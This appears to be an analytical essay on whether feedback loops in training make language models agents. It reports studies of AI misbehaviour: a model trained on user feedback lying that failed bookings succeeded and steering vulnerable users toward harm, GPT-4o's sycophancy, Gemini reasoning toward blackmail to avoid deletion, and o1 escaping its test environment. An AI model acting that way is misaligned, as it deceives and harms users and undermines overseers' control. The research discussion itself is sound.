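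Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that the benefits of one learner's influence go to another. It brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation stayed as high as 20%. It did not work well in the news simulation.

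Developers also choose among model versions, so they could act as an outer loop of this kind. If they chose by prediction error on web text, influencing the web would probably give no version an advantage. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of models train on shared collections of text that they all contaminate. A model that made the web easier to predict would make it easier for its competitors too, which is roughly the effect context swapping is designed to produce. The model would keep the advantage only if developers judged each version on data from its own users. Companies try out versions on live users, but usually only a few versions at a time, whereas the failures in these tests became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

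### Loss of diversity in models trained on their own outputs

Most of the evidence on closed training loops comes from research on model collapse, in which models trained on their own outputs become less varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2 (about a 16% chance), and reweights the die to match the rolls. Neither the new die nor any later die made from its rolls can produce a 2. Language models lose rare words and ideas in the same way. *No Model Required* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own outputs for six generations, and the variety of its text fell quickly unless the training data was filtered.

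Training models on their own outputs makes the text less diverse and so easier to predict. This is poor evidence for Kulveit's remark that a system without fixed priors would by default make its surroundings more predictable. Both effects come from closing the training loop, but the loss of diversity is caused by accumulated sampling error and happens even in a laboratory where nobody reads the text. The effect Kulveit describes has to work by changing what people write.

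Fresh human text mostly prevents the collapse. Hardt treats the training data as a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ comes from the latest model, $P_t$, and the rest from a fixed human distribution, $P^*$. Ignoring sampling error, retraining gives

$$P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*)$$

If half of the data is fresh, less than 1% of the original difference remains after seven rounds. If only a tenth is fresh, this takes 44 rounds. If developers keep all their old data, the difference shrinks even more slowly, but it still approaches zero.

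The weak point is the assumption that $P^*$ does not depend on the model. In the post's example, people learn the explanation and then write it in their own words, so even a perfect filter for machine-written text would keep their articles. But this alone doesn't give the model a lasting influence on what people write. The formula $0.3+0.5q$ also describes a world where half of all writers copy the model's output, whatever it is, and the other half use the explanation 60% of the time regardless of the model. The forecast still settles at 0.6, but this is just the rate among the independent writers, so the model's influence has cancelled out. The influence lasts only if people adopt some outputs more readily than others.

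*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models something close to this. In each round, simulated users choose the outputs they like best, the model trains on those, and the users' preferences drift towards what the model now produces. In the main experiment, an image generator started out producing ten kinds of picture in roughly equal shares. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes and the model trained only on the chosen images, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. When 90% of the training images in each round were real, the shares stayed nearly equal in both cases.

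The work by Wei and colleagues is the best formal support for a loop in which a model and its public keep changing each other, but the support is limited because they built the drift in preferences into the simulation. The lock-in also persisted when they varied how fast the users adapted, so much of it seems to come from users repeatedly choosing what they already liked. The direction of the drift depended on where the users and the model started, not on a choice by the model.

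Real training data probably lies between these extremes. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, but this can include pages written mostly by people. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training. Developers also clean their data and watermark or filter outputs. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) found theoretical support for such methods, but also cases where they can fail.

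### Expectations about AI that come true

In 2025 Kulveit described a version of the loop that starts with the assumptions people bring to a conversation with a model, for instance that it has a lasting self it wants to protect. The model predicts what character fits the conversation and behaves accordingly, which strengthens the assumption. Such conversations then enter the training data, and later models may behave this way by default.

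Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They trained one on ordinary data, one on data with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, one of which was misaligned and served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They wrote synthetic documents to match only some of the questions.

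| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI can clearly change how a model behaves, even on questions with no matching documents. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The differences partly persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples throughout training behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. However, adding bad examples only late in training left a lasting increase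 in misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained each variant once, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found a case where text on the web had almost no such effect. Recent web data included the chatbot phrase "As an AI language model, I don't have…", followed by a denial of feelings. A pretrained OLMo model could play a chatbot that used the phrase when a story called for one. Contrary to the paper's expectation, though, the model didn't pick up the phrase as its own. It gave the denial a probability near zero until supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied that probability by about 200. Evidently a model can learn how chatbots talk without talking that way by default.

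The result fits an objection in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which predicts that post-training will increasingly determine an AI's values as developers devote more of their computing power to it. Tice and colleagues' experiment does not settle this, because their post-training was simple and did not include the kind of reinforcement learning now common at large developers.

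Neither experiment closes the loop. Tice and colleagues wrote the documents about AI themselves, with help from other models, so their result doesn't show that a model's behaviour changes people's writing about AI enough to affect its successors. *Social Priors* (2026) doesn't show this either. It found that descriptions of AI users change how much models trust and cooperate with people, and suggested that these descriptions could become self-fulfilling over several generations.

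### When training rewards influence on users

Reinforcement learning can directly reward changing the world. If the reward comes from a user's reaction, training reinforces any output that improves the reaction, including one that works by changing the user's mind or actions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user feedback can quickly make a language model behave harmfully. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking tickets, advice about risky actions, and political questions.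 When the booking system failed, for example, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.

In the advice setting, the model comes closest to changing the world to get a better score. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. Those who did it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

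Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to manipulation and gave the model notes about each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while treating the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding safety data to the training mix had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of the booking.

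The researchers deliberately made the artificial users' feedback exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often this behavior would occur with real people. It does show that a modest amount of training is enough to produce it when the incentive exists.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the rollout started.

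The decision to launch also looked a little like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the choice of version. Still, a model can win approval by telling people what they already want to hear, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to change what users wanted.

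## Whether the result is an agent

Even if feedback led a language model to steer the world, people could still disagree about whether the model was an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) summarize agency as "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", which covers most uses of the word. People disagree about what counts as acting by itself and where the goals have to come from.

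### Agency as a short description

Kulveit's standard, that a system can be described briefly and efficiently by its goals, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished between describing a system by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. Kulveit told Filan that corporations and social movements can also be agents in this sense, even though their members are agents themselves.

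This standard does not depend on what a system is made of or how it learned. A closed training loop therefore matters only if it makes the model's behaviour easier to describe in terms of goals.

The useful test is whether a goal predicts what the system does next. Some goal fits almost any behaviour, which can make the standard look too easy to meet, but a goal found only afterwards does not shorten the description of that behaviour. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, once tried to persuade a journalist to divorce his wife. Most people took this as a failure, but Kulveit pointed out that the journalist probably wanted a juicy interview and got one. When a system receives conflicting instructions, whatever it does "could be interpreted as being aligned with something".

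The answer also depends on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. For language models, a large part of the frame is where the observer draws the boundary of the candidate agent. The candidate could be the network, the character it plays, the network together with its tools, or a whole series of models.

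### Agency as a history of learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system came to behave as it does. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It responds selectively to at least some inputs, and learning is part of how it came to do so.
- The process that shaped these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process works to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

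Butlin's main examples are AlexNet, an image classifier, and DQN, which learned to play Atari games. AlexNet receives the correct label after each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN sees only the screen and the score, and a move that scores nothing now may be necessary to reach a position where points are available. It handles this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it shifts the estimate in the direction of

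$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the total reward that DQN currently expects if it makes its best move from the new state, $s'$. If the new state is valuable, the estimate for the move that led there goes up even when $R$ is zero. DQN therefore comes to make moves because of what they lead to.

A thermostat is not an agent by this standard because it never learned anything. A purely pretrained model isn't one either. Its outputs don't affect its inputs during training, so it can't learn to exploit such an effect. Its outputs do become inputs when people use it, but Butlin says this only creates a situation where an agent's abilities would be useful. A system that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from that learning.

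This weakens the 2023 argument. Training a model on text that its predecessor influenced does make outputs affect later inputs. But Butlin argues that AlexNet would not learn to act instrumentally even if its outputs affected later pictures, because its learning method only compares each answer with the correct one. Next-token training makes the same kind of comparison, so closing the loop with ordinary prediction training would not produce an agent in Butlin's sense unless something like Krueger's outer loop selected models for their effects. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would produce one before release, without any feedback from deployment.

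Under Butlin's standard, if one coding model learned by trial and error and another learned by copying the first model's transcripts, only the first would be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. Butlin accepts this awkward consequence. The distinction may correctly explain why each model does what it does, but the second model could cause just as much trouble as the first.

### Agency as self-maintenance

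The enactive tradition in cognitive science sets the most demanding standard. It treats perception as something an organism does with its body, and traces goals to the organism's need to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran and others:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its environment.
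- **Normativity:** its need to survive determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with the environment and adjusts them by its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and because it depends on that metabolism, sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It also does the swimming itself. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but doesn't produce it, so it isn't the patient's action.

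Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails on individuality, because people build and maintain it and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. They argue that it also fails on normativity, because its training target comes from outside and nothing is at stake for it. They are less critical of it on asymmetry. A plain model only reacts to prompts, but software that lets it plan, keep notes and use tools moves it closer to being the source of what it does. They still call it an automaton, a "library-that-talks".

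Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, divide normativity into two parts, the ability to evaluate one's own behaviour and having criteria for success that are one's own. They argue that LLMs have neither. A reinforcement learning system can learn from the consequences of its behaviour whether that behaviour was good, but its reward function still comes from outside. They leave open whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense, and what self-maintenance would mean for a machine.

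Pezzulo and colleagues objected that LLMs are passive, and that organisms get a sense of "mattering" from learning through their bodies. Kulveit and colleagues replied that LLMs and organisms differ in passivity mostly by degree. They borrowed Simon McGregor's distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe. An LLM is situated in this sense because its outputs have effects.

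The reply deals fairly well with passivity, and a closed training loop would also answer one of Barandiaran and Almendros's objections, since the model's activity would then affect what it becomes. They allow that agency can be grounded in a self-sustaining network of habits as well as in a metabolism, and an output that keeps returning through the training data is a little like a habit. But the reply doesn't show that anything would matter to the model, because a system could affect the world and perceive the results within milliseconds without anything being good or bad for it.

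Active inference might supply the missing part. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that minimising expected free energy, the free energy an agent anticipates from a course of action, could serve as an artificial agent's intrinsic norm. The paper also considers the objection that such a system would only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. A more immediate difficulty for LLMs is that next-token training doesn't make them choose outputs to minimise expected free energy.

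### Five cases

Butlin judged the thermostat and the pretrained model, and Barandiaran and Almendros judged chatbots and the agents built from them. The other entries come from applying each standard's conditions.

| System | Short description (Kulveit) | Learning from consequences (Butlin) | Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Almendros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly: its mechanism is just as easy to describe | No | No |
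| Pretrained model without tools | No, though its characters may be | No | No |
| Chatbot | Largely, as a helpful assistant | Borderline | No |
| Coding agent with fixed weights | Yes | Yes, if it learned by reinforcement on long tasks | No, but it partly meets the asymmetry condition |
| Succession of models | Only if its goals predict more than the developer's do | Not from prediction training alone | No, though its activity affects what it becomes |

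The chatbot is a borderline case because its status depends on whether one output is a whole reply or a single token. Butlin denies agency to systems that merely learn which of several options brings the most reward when their choice doesn't change the situation. Training on ratings of single replies looks like this if each reply is one output. But if each token is an output, earlier choices change the situation for later ones, and the rating is feedback on a whole episode.

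The succession of models matters because the training loop never closes within a single model. Kulveit and colleagues require later models to identify with earlier ones, and refer to the idea that "the GPT lineage" is an agent. On this view, the web is the lineage's memory. A new model is trained on text about its predecessors and about what people expect of its successors, and gives answers that fit those expectations. The answers then influence what people write and build. A cycle takes a year, and governments and whole societies often react no faster.

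A company decides what each model trains on and when to release it, so the company's goals usually explain the series of models well enough without treating the lineage as a separate agent. There would be reason to treat it as one if, for example, a trait kept returning through web text while the developers tried to remove it. In Kulveit's view, the company and the lineage can both be agents, at different levels.

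### Whose goals are they?

A supporter of the simulator view can accept that the loop closes and still deny that the network becomes an agent. Feedback might give the assistant character steadier habits and a better understanding of its situation without giving the network any preference for this character over others. The effect of training on stories about AI, which Tice and colleagues measured, fits this reading, because the stories may just have changed which character the model plays.

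*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a July 2026 post, describes a newer form of this view, in which an LLM simulates a particular persona. According to the post, a simulator differs from the usual idea of an agent because it doesn't act directly on the world and has no stable core, such as a utility function, that predicts its behaviour across situations. The post argues that both differences are shrinking, because tools turn outputs into actions and post-training restricts what a model readily simulates.

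Its own main example suggests that the core is still weak. Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test as artificial and misbehaved anyway. It tended to avoid the bad option if it took the test for a trap, but might choose it if it took the test for a puzzle or a simulation. In one test, it could blackmail someone to avoid deletion, and it reasoned that doing so "perfectly fits the scenario". If a system had a stable wish to survive, or to look harmless, its behaviour should depend less on what kind of scenario it thinks it is in.

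The simulator reply is good evidence against attributing one fixed set of goals to a network, but it is less convincing as a denial of agency. If nearly every use of a model produces the same character, that character's goals predict the system's behaviour, and a simulated character with access to real tools can delete real files. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the network's own weights according to the consequences of its outputs. This gives the network a chance to learn how its outputs change its later inputs, which training only on other people's text does not, although it could learn about these effects without pursuing them.

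The best reply in defense of the tool view is that the system's aims come from outside it. A coding agent may work alone for ten hours, but its task comes from a user, its harness from a developer, and its habits from a training target that the developer chose. Barandiaran and Almendros support this part of the tool view, though they reject the idea that LLMs are ordinary instruments. Working within active inference, Wen (2025) similarly argues in *The Missing Reward* that current AI systems can't form and revise their own objectives. Wen calls even AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, a case of "simulated agency" because fixed rules define winning.

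Wen proposes replacing the external reward with preferences built into an active inference agent's model. A laboratory assistant would then avoid spilling corrosive chemicals because of its own preferences. But somebody has to build those preferences in, so the aim still comes from outside. People didn't choose their preferred body temperature either, which suggests that an external origin isn't enough to rule out agency.

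A better version of the tool view, that developers and users control the aims, is sometimes false. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. That aim came from the training signal, which differed from what anyone wanted. What a model says about itself is only weak evidence for the tool view. According to the self-predictors post, GPT-5.2 prefers descriptions of itself as a mechanical process or tool, but this may be because OpenAI trained it to talk that way.

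### Preferences without fixed priors

A system might act without having any preferences. Kulveit and Filan agreed that pretraining provides no fixed priors, so any preferences must come from post-training. An LLM's outputs are also predictions, so a fixed belief about what a helpful assistant would say leads the model directly to say it. Kulveit connected this to worries about political bias, since a model with fixed beliefs might shift the rest of the world's text towards them.

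Filan points out that people can undo safety training cheaply, which shows that the preference is shallow but not that it was absent. A cheap drug can suppress someone's appetite, but that doesn't mean the person was never hungry. A stronger objection is that the preferences arrive late in training. When people imagine possible futures, they rarely consider ones in which they freeze, whereas a model that gets its preferences late has already learned to continue all the stories in which the assistant behaves badly. This objection should weaken if developers make post-training a much larger part of training, as the AI Futures Project expects.

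The self-predictors post tries to define actions and goals without a reward or utility function, as kinds of belief. Its basic condition for an action is that the belief becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it:

$$P(x \mid \text{the system believes } x) > P(x)$$

The belief "I grab that glass of water" counts as an action if believing it makes the system's hand move. "I will be hydrated" would count too, so the post narrows actions to a smallest set of such beliefs that contains everything the system has learned about its actuator, the part that carries out its movements. A goal is a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions. Being hydrated is a goal, but the sunrise isn't, because it will happen anyway, and neither is freezing, because the system doesn't expect it.

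The post notes that this definition leaves out long-term goals that look unlikely at first. A child who hopes to win an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to, so by the definition winning one is not a goal. The post proposes adding a bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", strong enough that beliefs about diet and exercise adjust to it rather than the other way round. This bias is very close to a fixed prior, so the definition seems to need a fixed prior, which pretrained models lack.

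The definition also counts too much as a goal. Drivers expect their tyres to wear down, and the wear depends on their driving, but they aren't trying to wear them down. Likewise, a model could foresee that its explanations will spread across the web but not aim for that. The 2023 argument depends on this distinction between an effect and an aim.

### How models behave in a context loop

*If Anyone Builds It* argues against the tool view by citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. By Kulveit's standard this looks like agency, since "it was trying to get the tests working" is much shorter than a list of its steps. The behavior also fits the broad forecast that LLMs would act more like agents as they received more feedback.

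But the episode doesn't support the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. A model with tools can see the results of its actions during the run, and nothing here required those results to enter later training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so one would expect it to produce models that get round obstacles to finish a task. It explains this behaviour better than a wish to make the world more predictable does. Text about earlier AI systems may have contributed through the training loop, but tools and reinforcement learning look sufficient to explain the episode.

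Purposeful conduct of this kind doesn't show that a model's beliefs and preferences fit together neatly inside it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, fetch a key and reach a goal in a grid of text. They estimated its belief about its situation, $\hat q$, from its internal activations, and the value it placed on each state, $g$, from its choices. The gap for an action $a$ is

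$$R=\max_{a'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. The gap is zero if the model takes the best action by its own estimated beliefs and values.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model acted more consistently. But its decoded beliefs became less precise, so better knowledge of the situation doesn't explain the improvement. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

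The inferred values also provide a crude test of Kulveit's standard. When the model reasoned before moving, they predicted 45% of its moves in situations that Okcu and colleagues had held back, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Describing the model by its preferences therefore had modest success, although the method looked only one step ahead and a better description may exist.

Another of their experiments supports the simulator view. They gave the model its current situation together with reasoning it had produced in a different one. The model assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made. When the model was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, adding one sentence in favour of its second choice changed its preference every time. The text in the context evidently controls much of what the model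 does, whatever information about the grid its activations contain.

This is weak evidence about an agent like o1 because it comes from one small model in one grid. That model also couldn't see its earlier moves, so it had only a thin context loop. The gap is also compatible with what o1 did, because Kulveit's standard requires only that goals describe the behaviour well. A system can meet that standard over a long task while sometimes failing to act on what it knows.
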